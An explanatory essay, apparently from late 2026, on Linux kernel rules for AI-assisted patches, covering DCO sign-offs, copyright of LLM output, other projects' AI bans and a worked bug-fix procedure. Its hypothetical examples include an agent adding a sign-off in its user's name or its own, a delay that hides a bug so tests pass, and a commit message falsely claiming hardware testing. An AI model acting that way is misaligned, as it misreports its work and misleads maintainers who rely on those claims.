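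Nobody can hold a model accountable for what it certified, either. A person who signs falsely may face a lawsuit or trouble at work, and other developers may stop accepting their patches. A model cannot pay damages, and it may retain no record of the patch once the session ends.

The company that supplies a coding assistant has usually never seen the patch, so it is poorly placed to sign, even though a company is a legal person that can own copyright and answer for a false statement. The DCO is also a personal statement. According to a Linux Foundation wiki page from 2019, a company can sign a contributor agreement on behalf of its employees, but a DCO sign-off always comes from the individual contributor. Torvalds's 2004 proposal allowed for companies with their own release procedures, but a "release person" would still sign.

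Replying to Levin (2025), in *[RFC 0/2] Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, Jarkko Sakkinen argued that AI is not a person and has no responsibility, so the kernel needs no guidelines for it, just as nobody writes contribution guidelines for sed, a program that edits text. This is a reasonable argument against much of what Levin proposed that July. It works less well for sign-offs, because sed does only what its user's script specifies, while an agent may add a sign-off without being told to, because other commits have one.

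The adopted ban is stricter than the legal argument requires. People already let software write the line for them when they use git's "-s" option. The Linux Foundation says that the DCO does not prescribe this particular line, and that projects have sometimes recorded the certification in other ways. So a developer who had read a patch carefully could tell an agent to add their sign-off, and the certification would arguably be theirs, but the kernel's rule forbids this too. Levin gave no reason for the wider wording, but a rule without exceptions means an agent doesn't have to guess whether its user has read the patch, which it can't verify.

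### Someone to answer for the code

Maintainers also have a practical reason to want a person's name on a patch. They need someone who can explain the code now and fix it later. Torvalds said in 2004 that when a bug turned up, he wanted to see the name of the maintainer who had passed the patch on, since he might not know whether the original developer was still active.

In the 2025 debate, according to Corbet, Rostedt wanted the documentation to say that a sign-off means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. The DCO doesn't say this, but the kernel's two documents on AI and tools set a similar expectation. Williams thought this responsibility came with the sign-off itself, whatever tools the author had used. Levin wanted to rule out the excuse "it wasn't me, it was the AI!"

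The legal and practical reasons sometimes support different conclusions. A developer who owns all the rights to a piece of code but has forgotten how it works can truthfully certify the DCO, but won't be much help to a maintainer. An AI assistant might be able to explain and repair the same code, but it can't certify anything. According to the November 2026 policy, an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it, "except in a few very rare cases".

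As models improve, the practical argument for requiring a person's sign-off depends more on whether someone will still be reachable, since it can no longer depend on people being better programmers. A maintainer who finds a bug two years later can write to the address in the sign-off, and the signer may answer. But the signer may have changed jobs, which is one reason Torvalds wanted the names of everyone who had handled the patch.

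### The chain of sign-offs

Suppose Ana writes a fix for a network driver and emails it to Ben, who maintains that driver. Ben sends it to Chen, who collects networking patches for Torvalds. (All three are invented.) The tags would then end like this:

```
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Ben Okafor <ben@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Chen Li <chen@example.org>
```

Ana signs under clause (a), because she wrote the fix. Ben and Chen sign under clause (c), because they passed it on unchanged. Chen may never have heard of Ana, but he knows Ben and has some idea of how carefully Ben works. Torvalds said in 2004 that he was in a similar position, and trusted a patch because Morton had sent it, even if he didn't know the author. Developers generally know the next person in the chain but not everyone in it, and the sign-offs record the rest.

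This makes the first sign-off especially important. Under clause (c), Ben states that another person certified the patch before him. If an agent added Ana's line and Ana never decided to sign, no person certified the patch before Ben, so his statement is false, though he made it in good faith. Chen's statement is literally true, because Ben did certify the patch, but it depends on Ben's. Neither Ben nor Chen can tell from the tags, because Ana's line looks the same whoever added it.

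### Why Co-developed-by doesn't suit an AI tool

An AI tool could not correctly use the Co-developed-by tag in Levin's July 2025 drafts. An older rule requires the co-author's Signed-off-by to follow that tag, but AI tools are banned from adding a Signed-off-by.

The checkpatch.pl script enforces the older rule. Cook, who otherwise approved of Levin's proposed tag, asked him to change the script to accept a Co-developed-by line with no email address and no matching sign-off. That would have worked technically, but the tag could then have referred to either a person who had certified the DCO or a program that could not.

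Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another kernel developer, objected to the tag for a different reason. Levin had demonstrated it on a patch in which Claude corrected "dont" to "don't" in a documentation file. Chehab replied that the LLM was just doing what any spellchecker would do, not developing anything. His objection wouldn't apply to a patch where an agent wrote a whole function, but the missing sign-off is a problem in both cases.

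A patch from March 2026 shows how the tags work when two people and an AI tool contribute. Hung and Wentland, in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, added a check for badly formatted Assisted-by lines, and their own patch carried these tags (email addresses omitted):

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6
Co-developed-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Harry Wentland
```

Hung is a co-author, so his sign-off comes directly after his Co-developed-by line. Wentland signs last. Claude appears only in the Assisted-by line, which requires no sign-off. The rules at the time called for an Assisted-by line, but the November 2026 version does not.

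Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, also forbids contributors to list an AI tool as a co-author, according to LWN. Its policy requires them to disclose AI help but bans "co-developed" and "assisted-by" lines for AI tools.

### A commit message with the wrong tags

Suppose Ana had asked an AI agent to find out why her network driver leaks memory, fix it, and commit the result. The agent finds a buffer that the driver never frees when setup fails. It writes the fix and commits it with this message:

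```
net: exnet: free the receive buffer when setup fails

(A paragraph explaining the leak and the fix)

Fixes: 3f2a9c81d4e7 ("net: exnet: add receive buffer")
Co-developed-by: ExampleAI <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: ExampleAI <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
```

The last three lines are wrong. The Co-developed-by line presents a program as a co-author. The line below it contains a certification that the program can't make. The last line has the right name, but the agent added it before Ana had seen the patch.

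Errors like these can arise without any intent to deceive. An agent that works in Ana's account normally uses her git settings, which hold her name and email address, and "git commit -s" copies them into a sign-off. NVIDIA's *DCO and Licensing*, a guide for contributors to another project, shows how a developer sets a name and address, then adds "-s" when committing. Git cannot detect whether Ana or her agent typed the command.

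The agent could also use the option because the kernel's guide to submitting patches calls for a sign-off and mentions "git commit -s" as a way to add it automatically. The agent would see sign-offs throughout the project's history, too. In Levin's July 2025 demonstration, Claude committed the spelling correction under his name but left out the sign-off. When he asked about attribution, it cited an instruction not to add one, from a file in that copy of the source. An agent that has not read such an instruction may well add a sign-off.

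The agent might add a sign-off in its own name to satisfy checkpatch.pl. If it credits itself with a Co-developed-by line, the script warns that no matching sign-off follows, and the agent could respond by adding one.

Under the November 2026 rules, the corrected message is shorter:

```
net: exnet: free the receive buffer when setup fails

(A paragraph explaining the leak and the fix)

Fixes: 3f2a9c81d4e7 ("net: exnet: add receive buffer")
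Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
```

Under the April or summer rules, the message would also have had an Assisted-by line. The text of Ana's sign-off is the same as before, but she has now reviewed the patch and added it herself.

Ana can run "git commit --amend", which opens the latest commit message for editing, and delete the three lines. Then she has to read the patch. She should check that no other part of the driver frees the buffer, because freeing memory twice can be worse than leaking it. She should confirm that the commit in the Fixes line introduced the leak, and that the explanation in the message is true. She also has to make sure she has the right to submit the code under the file's licence. If she can't explain a line, she needs to work it out or rewrite it.

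Once she is satisfied, she can add her Signed-off-by line with "git commit --amend --signoff". If she has made other commits on top, she needs git's interactive rebase, which lets her edit older commits.

It's easier to prevent the mistake than to correct it. Ana can tell the agent never to use "-s", or to leave committing to her. She could also keep the agent away from her git settings. Cook said in the July 2025 discussion that he runs his agent as a separate user inside a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. He didn't say why, but an agent run this way wouldn't normally pick up his name and email address.

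### Signing without reading

Ana could also skip the review and just run the last command, and nobody who received the patch could tell from the tags. A critic could reasonably say that the ban only makes the person run the command instead of the agent, and that the sign-off then becomes a formality.

Defenders of the rule can reply that people have been able to sign code they didn't understand since Torvalds designed the sign-off in 2004. He meant it to be light, with no "extra paperwork", and wrote that its purpose was to document how the developers worked, not to prove authorship. Viro made a related point in 2025 when he called LLM tools "a force multiplier" for developers who had for years been sending machine-generated patches they didn't understand.

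But Viro's phrase also shows the limits of this reply. A developer who signed carelessly in 2010 had usually at least written the code, copied it, or run a tool whose behavior reviewers knew. With an agent, someone can sign a patch they have never opened, and so may know nothing about the code's origin, which is the one subject the DCO covers. Red Hat, which supports AI-assisted contributions and acknowledges a commercial interest in AI, says that the real point of the DCO is responsibility, and that maintainers can reasonably expect the contributor to have done some checking. A signer who never opened the patch has not met that expectation.

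The rule still has some effect on careless signers, because it leaves them without an excuse. Ana can't say that the agent signed for her without admitting that she broke the rules, and her name is on the patch if it goes wrong. This probably matters most to people who want to keep contributing, such as Ben, who relies on Chen's good opinion and so has reason to be careful about what he forwards. It matters much less to a newcomer who sends one patch and never returns. In August 2025, Corbet doubted that a documented duty to understand the code would slow the flow of patches from people who don't understand it. The first person in the chain with much to lose from those patches is often the maintainer who receives them.

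## Whether AI-written code can be certified under the kernel's licence

The Linux kernel documentation requires anyone who signs off on AI-written code to make sure that it is compatible with GPL-2.0-only. This requirement stayed the same from April to November 2026. Contributors can check some of what it covers, such as the licence label on a file, but they can't check whether the model was repeating something from its training data.

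AI-generated code raises two separate legal problems. It may copy code that belongs to somebody, which would be copyright infringement and could force the kernel developers to remove the patch. Or it may belong to nobody, because US copyright law only protects what humans create. In that case there would be no copyright to license under the GPL. The code could stay in the kernel, but other people may be free to reuse it without following the GPL.

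### What a contributor can check

The licence label is the easy part. A kernel source file normally starts with a line like this:

```
// SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0-only
```

SPDX is a standard list of short names for licences. A contributor can check whether a file has an SPDX line and whether that line names a licence the kernel accepts. But an AI assistant can put a valid SPDX line above a function it has reproduced from a proprietary product.

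GPL-2.0-only also excludes some open-source code. Code under the MIT licence or the three-clause BSD licence can go into the kernel if its copyright notice stays with it. Code under version 3 of the GPL can't, and the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers the Apache License 2.0 incompatible with version 2 as well. Models learn from public code under all of these licences. QEMU, an emulator project, banned AI-written code in 2025. Its *Code provenance* notes that even a model trained only on open-source code would have learned from some code whose terms didn't suit the project.

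A contributor can check for copied passages by searching the kernel source and public code for distinctive parts of the output, such as an odd constant or an unusual comment. Some assistants can flag long suggestions that match existing open-source code, and Red Hat recommends turning that feature on. These searches miss proprietary code and can miss copies with renamed variables. Even when there is a match, the licence may still be unclear, because popular snippets appear in many projects under different terms.

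The tool's terms of use should also not claim the output for the vendor or limit what users may do with it, since the GPL lets everyone who receives the code change it and pass it on. But a vendor can only give up its own rights, so its permission doesn't cover a function that the model reproduces from someone else's code. Daniel Berrangé, who wrote QEMU's ban, warned that vendors have "an inherent conflict of interest" when they tell users that they can choose any licence for the output. Some vendors promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims, which may reassure the contributor's employer but doesn't protect the other companies that ship the kernel.

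None of these checks shows what data the model was trained on. Vendors rarely publish their training data in full, and a model doesn't record the sources for each line it writes. Asking the assistant whether it copied something doesn't help much, because it generates its answer the same way it generates the code.

### How often models repeat existing code

In 2021, before Copilot's general release, GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler studied how often the tool repeated code from its training data. He took Python suggestions that GitHub employees had received in their daily work and searched the training data for long overlaps. He found about one relevant case for every ten weeks of one person's use. Many programmers had already copied most of the repeated passages, and Copilot tended to produce them near the start of a file, where it had little context.

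LiCoEval, a benchmark that Weiwei Xu and colleagues published in 2024, tested 14 models. They gave each model a description and the beginning of an existing open-source function and had it write the rest. They then counted the results too close to the original to have plausibly been written independently. Even the top-performing models produced such code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models also failed to name the right licence for it, especially when the code was under the GPL or a similar licence.

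One percent is low for a single function but not for a large body of work. If each function independently had a 1% chance of being a copy, the chance of at least one copy among 100 functions would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That probably overstates the risk for the kernel, since the test used descriptions of existing functions, whereas developers usually want new ones. Both studies predate the agents that kernel developers now use, and neither included kernel patches.

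Red Hat thinks ordinary use rarely leads to copying. It says that people who substantiated their early claims about Copilot had typically deliberately prompted the tool to reproduce code they already knew. Since then, Red Hat has seen no credible evidence that popular tools "systematically replicate" substantial parts of their training data. This is compatible with a copying rate of one or two percent, and Red Hat accepts that occasional copying happens. But copies of unpublished code would be hard to detect, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that tools rarely copy proprietary code than that they rarely copy open-source code.

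Much of the kernel's code calls internal functions that exist nowhere else, so when a model reproduces existing code in a kernel patch, the most likely source is probably the kernel itself. The copied code would then have the right licence, although it might still omit the original author's copyright notice.

### Three cases under the DCO

How well the DCO's clauses fit depends on how much the person contributed. Suppose Ana is writing a network driver. She types `if (!buf)` and her editor adds `return -ENOMEM;`, the usual way to report that memory has run out. Clause (a) requires that she created the contribution at least in part and has the right to submit it. She can confidently sign because she wrote the code around the line, and the line itself is so short and standard that copyright almost certainly doesn't cover it.

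Now suppose the driver needs a function to reset the device after an error. Ana decides the order of the steps, the locks to hold and the error codes to return, and an assistant writes 40 lines. Clause (a) still fits, because part of the work is hers. Her right to submit it is less certain, since she can't know whether the 40 lines match someone else's code. She could reduce the doubt by telling the assistant to adapt the reset function of a similar kernel driver. Then clause (b) would fit well, because she'd know which earlier work the function came from and that its licence allows the change.

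Clause (b) of the Developer Certificate of Origin offers less help to a contributor who doesn't know that the model drew on other code. She could honestly certify the code's licence "to the best of my knowledge", but that wouldn't make the copy legal.

In the third case, Ana asks an agent to fix a memory leak, and it returns a finished patch with a commit message. If she changes nothing, it is hard to argue that she created part of it. The patch partly fits clause (b), because it modifies kernel code that the GPL lets her modify, but on a natural reading the clause also requires her to have made at least part of the modification. Clause (c) does not cover a patch from an agent, because it requires that she received the patch from another person who certified it.

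The kernel developers have accepted patches like this anyway. An LLM wrote all of Levin's hash-table patch, and the objections were about disclosure and review, not about his right to sign off on it. Red Hat defends the generous reading, arguing that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be a human's creative expression, and that developers have always signed off on routine code that copyright doesn't protect.

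That argument is convincing for a three-line leak fix, which may have only one sensible form. It is harder to accept for a new 2,000-line driver that an agent wrote from a single prompt, because there is far more text that could be a copy and less of it is Ana's. The kernel's rules treat both patches the same way.

### When the output copies someone's code

Infringement requires copying, so two programmers who independently write the same loop don't infringe each other's copyright. This defence is harder to use for an LLM's output, because the original may well have been in its training data. Under US law, good faith doesn't excuse infringement, although it can reduce the damages. Ana could therefore sign honestly and still submit infringing code.

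The case closest to the kernel's problem began in November 2022, when a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. They argued that the tool reproduced open-source code without the notices and conditions that the code's licences require. The trial judge dismissed the claim about removed copyright information, partly because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but he let a claim for breach of open-source licences go ahead. The question of whether copies must be identical went to a federal appeals court in 2024.

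Better-known rulings have been about training. In June 2025, in a case brought by authors against Anthropic, a federal judge in California held that training an LLM on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The authors had not claimed that the model's output copied their books, so the ruling doesn't help someone deciding whether to sign a patch. A Munich court did rule on output in November 2025. It found that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright, and it held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who had typed the prompts. That may reassure users, but a contributor who sends the output to a public mailing list makes and distributes another copy.

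Whether AI-written code can be certified under the kernel's licence was still unsettled in 2026. Paolo Bonzini (2026) wrote in *docs/devel* in May that unintentional reproduction of copyrighted code remained an open legal question, and that projects accepting AI-assisted work "have not run into serious legal trouble so far".

### When nobody owns the output

The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. Guidance it issued in 2023, which LPAR quotes, lets people who use AI claim "their own contributions" to a work. Applicants should say which parts a person wrote and which parts the AI generated. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still own what they write themselves, the creative changes they make to AI output, and the way they select and arrange it.

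US courts have agreed that a work can't be registered for copyright if an AI system is named as its only author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture this way. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Since Thaler hadn't claimed to be the author himself, the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must add to count as one. Jason Allen raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit, after the Copyright Office refused to register an image he had refined with more than 600 prompts.

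Ana therefore owns the driver code around the completed line. In the reset function, she owns whatever she wrote or creatively changed, but probably not the lines the assistant produced from her instructions, however detailed. In the leak fix, she may own nothing. The answer may differ outside the US. In Debian's discussion *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (February 2026), one participant doubted that a Linux distribution could assign copyright in AI-generated material to the contributor under EU law.

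A lack of copyright doesn't make code incompatible with GPL-2.0-only, because there is no owner to object to its being in the kernel. Source files have always mixed copyrighted and uncopyrighted material, and Red Hat points out that an open-source licence only ever applied to the copyrighted part. Red Hat says the existing notices can stay as they are in most cases.

Red Hat sees more difficulty when AI generates an entire file, because a copyright and licence notice may be inappropriate until human changes make the file copyrightable. The kernel still expects a licence label, so an unedited AI-written driver would carry a GPL label even though, at least in the US, it may contain nothing to license.

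### Does undisclosed AI code cancel the GPL?

In October 2026, after the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the Assisted-by tag, the blog LPAR argued that the decision would free companies from the GPL. Under the Copyright Office's guidance, AI output has no copyright in the US, and anyone who wants protection for a mixed work must disclose which parts are AI-generated. LPAR concluded that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel are AI-generated, nobody can claim copyright in it, and companies can take it without sharing their changes.

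The argument's first steps are roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A person's copyright begins when they write the code and doesn't depend on a disclosure in a commit message. The guidance applies at registration, which a US work needs before its author can sue for infringement. An author who remembers what they wrote can state it on the registration form.

The kernel's age is an even bigger obstacle to the argument. Its developers wrote millions of lines before AI coding assistants existed, and the git history dates each change. A company that shipped a closed version would be copying that code too. To escape the GPL, it would have to find and replace everything humans had written, which would be close to writing a new kernel.

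The tag wouldn't have helped much anyway. "Assisted-by: LLM" looked the same on a patch with one generated line as on a patch that an agent had written entirely. The longer April version named the model but didn't identify the generated lines, so neither version would have given the Copyright Office the breakdown it asks for.

A more modest version of LPAR's claim seems correct. If a developer sues over a recent file, the defendant can say that an LLM wrote the disputed lines and ask for proof that a person did, which is harder to provide when records are poor. Anyone in the US might also be free to take a self-contained driver that AI wrote. As AI writes more of the new code, the part of the kernel that the GPL can't protect will grow, whatever contributors disclose. LPAR notes that the courts have not fully settled the law.

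LPAR also quotes LWN's report that some developers worry about "companies maintaining private kernels with LLM help", and treats this as a sign that those developers expect the GPL to fail. Their worry is more likely that companies will use LLMs to maintain their own modified kernels instead of sending the changes to mainline. The GPL has always allowed that for kernels a company doesn't distribute.

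### Can anyone honestly sign?

When the press reported the policy in April 2026, penguinrebellion (2026) objected on a social network that the policy gives individual contributors a responsibility nobody can accept in good conscience, because no one can guarantee that an assistant didn't paste in stolen proprietary code or code under an incompatible licence. The user compared this to a company having a subcontractor promise something both know to be impossible, so that there is a signature to point to.

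In 2025, kernel developer Steven Rostedt raised the possibility of a court ruling against AI-generated code. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) covers the legal side. The DCO gives the project a record of who certified what, but it can't make infringing code lawful. If a court ruled that some kinds of LLM output infringe copyright, the developers would have to find and replace the affected code, even if every signer had acted in good faith.

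Red Hat replies that the objection overstates what the DCO requires, because a signer only states a belief about their right to submit the code. It adds that companies once feared "laundered" code, meaning contributions that hid someone else's copyrighted work, and that those fears proved unfounded. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes AI-generated code as "potentially non-transparent third-party content" and advises companies to manage it as they already manage open-source components, with organisational rules and technical checks.

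The comparison with laundered code has a weakness, because a person who copies a function knows it, but a model may copy one without anyone knowing. Bonzini made a similar point in his reply to Red Hat, writing that attentiveness and oversight "are not a practical way to address" accidental copying. Even a careful reader who would spot a missing lock could miss a copied function, because nothing about it looks wrong.

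The objection is strong against the wording of the kernel's AI policy but weaker against the DCO. The policy makes the submitter responsible for "ensuring" that the code meets the licensing requirements. Read literally, this requires a guarantee that Ana can't give for the 40-line function. Under the DCO, she certifies that she has the right to submit the code. She can reasonably believe that she does if she has checked the tool's terms, searched for matches and kept to code that is specific to the kernel. The policy would be easier to defend if it required those checks instead of a guarantee.

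Those checks would also protect contributors. A contributor who had looked for copied code and found none would be in a much better position than one who had good reason to suspect copying and signed off anyway.

### QEMU, Gentoo and NetBSD

Three other projects considered the same uncertainty and decided to exclude AI-written code or at least presume against it. NetBSD's rule is the simplest. Its commit guidelines already told developers not to commit "tainted" code and, before committing someone else's work, to ask the authors whether they had written all of it themselves. NetBSD's *misc/58260* (2024) records that in May 2024 the project added that code from an LLM "is presumed to be tainted code" and needs written approval from the core developers.

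This follows from the older rule, because LLM output has no author to ask. NetBSD puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to commit the output, without claiming that all of it is copied, while the Linux kernel lets that person vouch for the code. Some kinds of copying are also a bigger problem for NetBSD. It mostly uses permissive BSD licences, so a function copied from the Linux kernel would bring in the GPL's conditions, though the same function would be harmless in another Linux driver.

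Gentoo went further, and its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to ban AI-assisted contributions. The ban was proposed on the grounds that the copyright status of generated content was still unclear and that nearly all LLMs had been trained on huge amounts of copyrighted material, as well as for reasons of quality and ethics. The wording Michał Górny announced covers any content made "with the assistance of" AI language tools, so even a line completed by such a tool could break the ban. The council said it could revisit the decision for a tool that raised no copyright, quality or ethical concerns, so a change in copyright law alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

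The Gentoo ban applies only to the project's own material, such as its scripts for building packages. The proposal conceded that Gentoo couldn't do much about AI use in the programs it packages. Gentoo users who install Linux 7.0 or later therefore run a kernel with AI-assisted code in it. It's FOSS described the Gentoo and NetBSD rules as still in place in April 2026.

QEMU is the most useful comparison because it uses the same DCO as the kernel and its developers based their arguments on the DCO's text. In a patch posted in June 2025, Berrangé wrote that claiming compliance with clause (b) or (c) for AI-generated code was "not considered credible" while there was no consensus on the licensing of such code. The developers were less sure of this reading than QEMU's ban suggests. Markus Armbruster, who posted the patch, said it had gone unmerged for over a year because Berrangé worried that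 he had read too much into the DCO. The adopted text called it "unclear" how a contributor could comply.

The project then looked for exceptions. One proposal, in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, would have admitted changes with little creative content, such as mechanical edits. A later commit by Bonzini to the same document invited contributors to explain why they could credibly claim compliance for a particular use. Bonzini wrote that exceptions don't "solve the AI copyright problem". An exception only means that the project finds the contributor's argument reasonable.

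In May 2026 Bonzini proposed replacing the ban. He argued that if nobody can rule out copied code, the project should limit the possible damage by allowing AI only where it could easily remove the code later. His proposal would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, but not for core code that other parts depend on unless a maintainer agreed in advance. Bonzini and Berrangé both post from Red Hat addresses, so people at the same company had written the ban, publicly defended AI-assisted work and now suggested a compromise.

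Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, questioned the last part. A maintainer can choose to take on extra review work, but the whole project bears the risk of having to remove infringing code, so he asked why one maintainer should be able to accept that risk. Michael Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer could judge when code was so specific to QEMU that it could not have been copied by accident. As an example, Bonzini said he would accept a basic skeleton that an LLM generated from documentation the contributor had already written, because the design came from a person.

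Maydell's question also applies to the kernel. Each kernel maintainer decides whether to take AI-assisted patches, but a copyright claim would affect everyone who distributes the kernel. The kernel has no equivalent of the 20-line limit, so a contributor may submit AI-written code even for its most central parts.

The catalogue Open Source Says No still listed QEMU's ban on AI-generated code as of its last check on 12 October 2026, but QEMU had lifted the ban by early December. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, QEMU now accepts AI-generated code if contributors mark it with an "AI-used-for" tag and take responsibility for it. They must also write their own messages to maintainers, although they may use AI to correct the grammar.

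Other projects have moved in the same direction. Debian's developers rejected a ban in August 2026 and chose to encourage disclosure without requiring it (Pogorelec, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, 2026). Libreboot, which makes free start-up firmware for computers, gave up its total ban in November. It now tries to keep AI-generated contributions low and allows exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026).

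These reversals don't mean the projects resolved the legal question. Bonzini wrote that the concern behind QEMU's ban was unchanged, but he thought the tools had become more useful and a lawsuit seemed less likely. QEMU's new rules still exclude large AI-generated changes because its developers could not agree on them.

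## Preparing an AI-assisted patch, step by step

A contributor who gets a patch from an AI assistant still has to check that the bug is real and that the fix works, and find out who should receive the patch. Since summer 2026, the coding-assistants document has included a nine-step procedure for this work, which assistants "MUST" follow when people use them to find and fix bugs. The April version had no such procedure, and one of the steps relies on a document that Torvalds merged on 15 May, so the procedure is probably no older than that.

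The stated reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The kernel developer Willy Tarreau had been working on the same problem that spring. In a series of documentation patches dated 26 April, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] Documentation*, set minimum requirements for AI-assisted reports, based on discussions on the list for reporting security bugs. A week later, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, wrote that reports nobody had checked by hand often lacked context, speculated about the bug's impact and contained unnecessary formatting. Reports were usually good enough when the sender had verified both the bug and the proposed fix.

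The procedure in the Linux kernel documentation applies that lesson while the assistant is still working:

1. Read the process documents in full.
2. Note the commit and locate a bug.
3. Try to write a reproducer, which is a program that triggers the bug.
4. Write a fix.
5. Build the kernel and verify the fix.
6. Commit the fix without a sign-off.
7. Identify the maintainers and mailing lists.
8. State what could not be done.
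9. Judge whether the bug is a vulnerability, and leave the result to a person.

The November 2026 version has the same nine steps as the summer version, except that step 6 of the summer version also included adding an Assisted-by tag. Neither version has a similar procedure for new features, although most of the steps after the third would be just as useful for those.

### Finding the bug

Suppose Ana asks an agent to look for memory errors in her exnet driver. The agent must first read the kernel's process documents and any others that Ana mentions. It must not rely on isolated passages from a keyword search, as agents often do. An agent that searched for "Signed-off-by" might find the instructions for adding the tag but miss the page that forbids agents from adding it.

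The agent then notes the commit it is working from. The kernel's source changes every day, so a claim about a particular line means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to. Ana also needs the commit to see how old her copy is. If it is three weeks old, someone may already have fixed the bug, so she should check mainline and linux-next before going further.

The driver has a background job that reads the network card's error counters once a second and stores them in memory. When an administrator detaches the driver from the card, this function cleans up:

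```
static void exnet_remove(struct pci_dev *pdev)
{
        struct exnet_priv *priv = pci_get_drvdata(pdev);

        unregister_netdev(priv->netdev);
        cancel_delayed_work(&priv->stats_work);
        kfree(priv->stats);
        free_netdev(priv->netdev);
}
```

The agent reports a problem with the second call. `cancel_delayed_work()` cancels a run of the job that hasn't started yet, but it doesn't wait for one already in progress on another processor. That run can still write its counters to `priv->stats` after the next line has freed the memory, a bug called a use-after-free. By then the kernel may be using the memory for something else.

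### Reproducing it

Many wrong explanations of a bug sound plausible. The procedure requires the assistant to try to demonstrate any nontrivial bug, because many of the unverified reports that maintainers receive turn out to be invalid, and maintainers may ignore a report without a reproducer.

The agent writes a script that detaches and reattaches the driver at random moments in a virtual machine with an emulated card. It builds the kernel with KASAN, a debugging feature that reports the use of freed memory. The job spends about a tenth of a millisecond of each second reading the counters, so a random detachment would trigger the bug only about once in 10,000 tries. To make the test practical, the agent adds a 50-millisecond delay just before the job stores the counters. The bug should now appear about once in 20 tries, and it appears 11 times in 200.

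Ana should read one of the KASAN reports herself. The report lists the function that used the memory and the function that freed it, which should be the job and `exnet_remove()`. If it lists others, the script has triggered a different bug, or the agent has created one with its changes to the driver. The added delay is acceptable because it only widens a gap that already exists, but it would be a bad sign if the agent had kept changing the driver until something crashed.

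If the script never triggers the bug, the agent may have misread the code, perhaps by missing another function that stops the job before `exnet_remove()` runs. In that case the work should end there. Or the bug may be real but too rare to trigger, or need hardware that Ana doesn't have. The procedure lets the assistant continue without a reproducer as long as it says it doesn't have one. Ana has to decide which explanation is more likely, and she probably shouldn't continue unless she can explain from the code how the job and the cleanup would collide.

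### Writing a fix and testing it

Writing a fix is compulsory. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel* reports that Torvalds had become annoyed with developers who used AI to find bugs and then left the fixing to others. An assistant can usually write the fix with little extra effort from its user, while a maintainer who receives only the report has to start from the beginning.

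The procedure recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, since the model still has its reasoning available and will generally produce a more accurate fix. But any mistake in that reasoning is still there too. Ana could therefore write the fix in the original session, then have the model check the fix for problems in a new session, without showing it the explanation from the first session.

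Suppose the agent's first fix is to add one line before the memory is freed:

```
        msleep(100);
```

This makes the cleanup wait for a tenth of a second. The job in the test needs only half that time, so it always finishes first, and the agent reports 200 detachments without an error. That looks like strong evidence. If the bug still appeared once in 20 tries, the chance of 200 clean tries in a row would be 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 20,000. (After only 20 clean tries it would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a short test would have shown very little.)

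But the bug is still there. On a busy machine or with a slow card, the job could take longer than a tenth of a second, and the driver would write to freed memory again. The fix hides the symptom under the test's conditions, so repeating the test under those conditions would not reveal the bug. Ana has to notice it by reading the patch. Two common warning signs are a delay with no explanation for its length and a new check that skips the code where the crash occurred.

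She tells the agent to make the cleanup wait for the job itself, however long it takes:

```
-       cancel_delayed_work(&priv->stats_work);
+       cancel_delayed_work_sync(&priv->stats_work);
```

The agent runs the test again and gets another 200 clean tries. This time Ana can also explain why the error can't occur.

The procedure allows the assistant to re-run a complete analysis instead of using a reproducer. This is weaker evidence, because a model that analyzed the code incorrectly the first time may repeat the mistake. But it may be the only evidence available for bugs that nobody can trigger on demand.

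The fix also must not add build warnings. Suppose the compiler now warns about an unused variable in `exnet_remove()` that the agent created for the first fix and left behind. The variable is harmless, but the warning shows that the agent didn't clean up after changing its approach, so Ana should look for other leftovers, especially the 50-millisecond delay, which must not end up in the patch. Finally, the patch has to pass checkpatch.pl, though the wrong fix would have passed too.

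### Describing the fix and the test

The agent commits the fix with a message that describes the problem and the solution. The first draft of the message calls the bug critical and ends with "Tested extensively on exnet hardware, no regressions found". The testing claim is entirely false because the card was emulated, the only test was the detachment script, and nobody looked for regressions.

A maintainer would have no easy way to discover this. Overstated tests are harmful because maintainers use them to decide how carefully to look at a patch and whether to try it themselves. Ana should compare each claim about testing with the logs, or repeat the test. The corrected message looks like this:

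```
net: exnet: wait for the stats job before freeing its memory

exnet_remove() calls cancel_delayed_work(), which does not wait for
a job that is already running. The job can then write to priv->stats
after exnet_remove() has freed it. Call cancel_delayed_work_sync()
instead, which waits.

In a virtual machine with KASAN and a 50 ms delay added to the job,
unbinding the driver in a loop triggered the bug in 11 of 200 tries.
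With this fix, the bug did not occur in 200 tries. I have no exnet card,
so I could not test on real hardware.

Fixes: 8b41d07ce25a ("net: exnet: read error counters in background")
```

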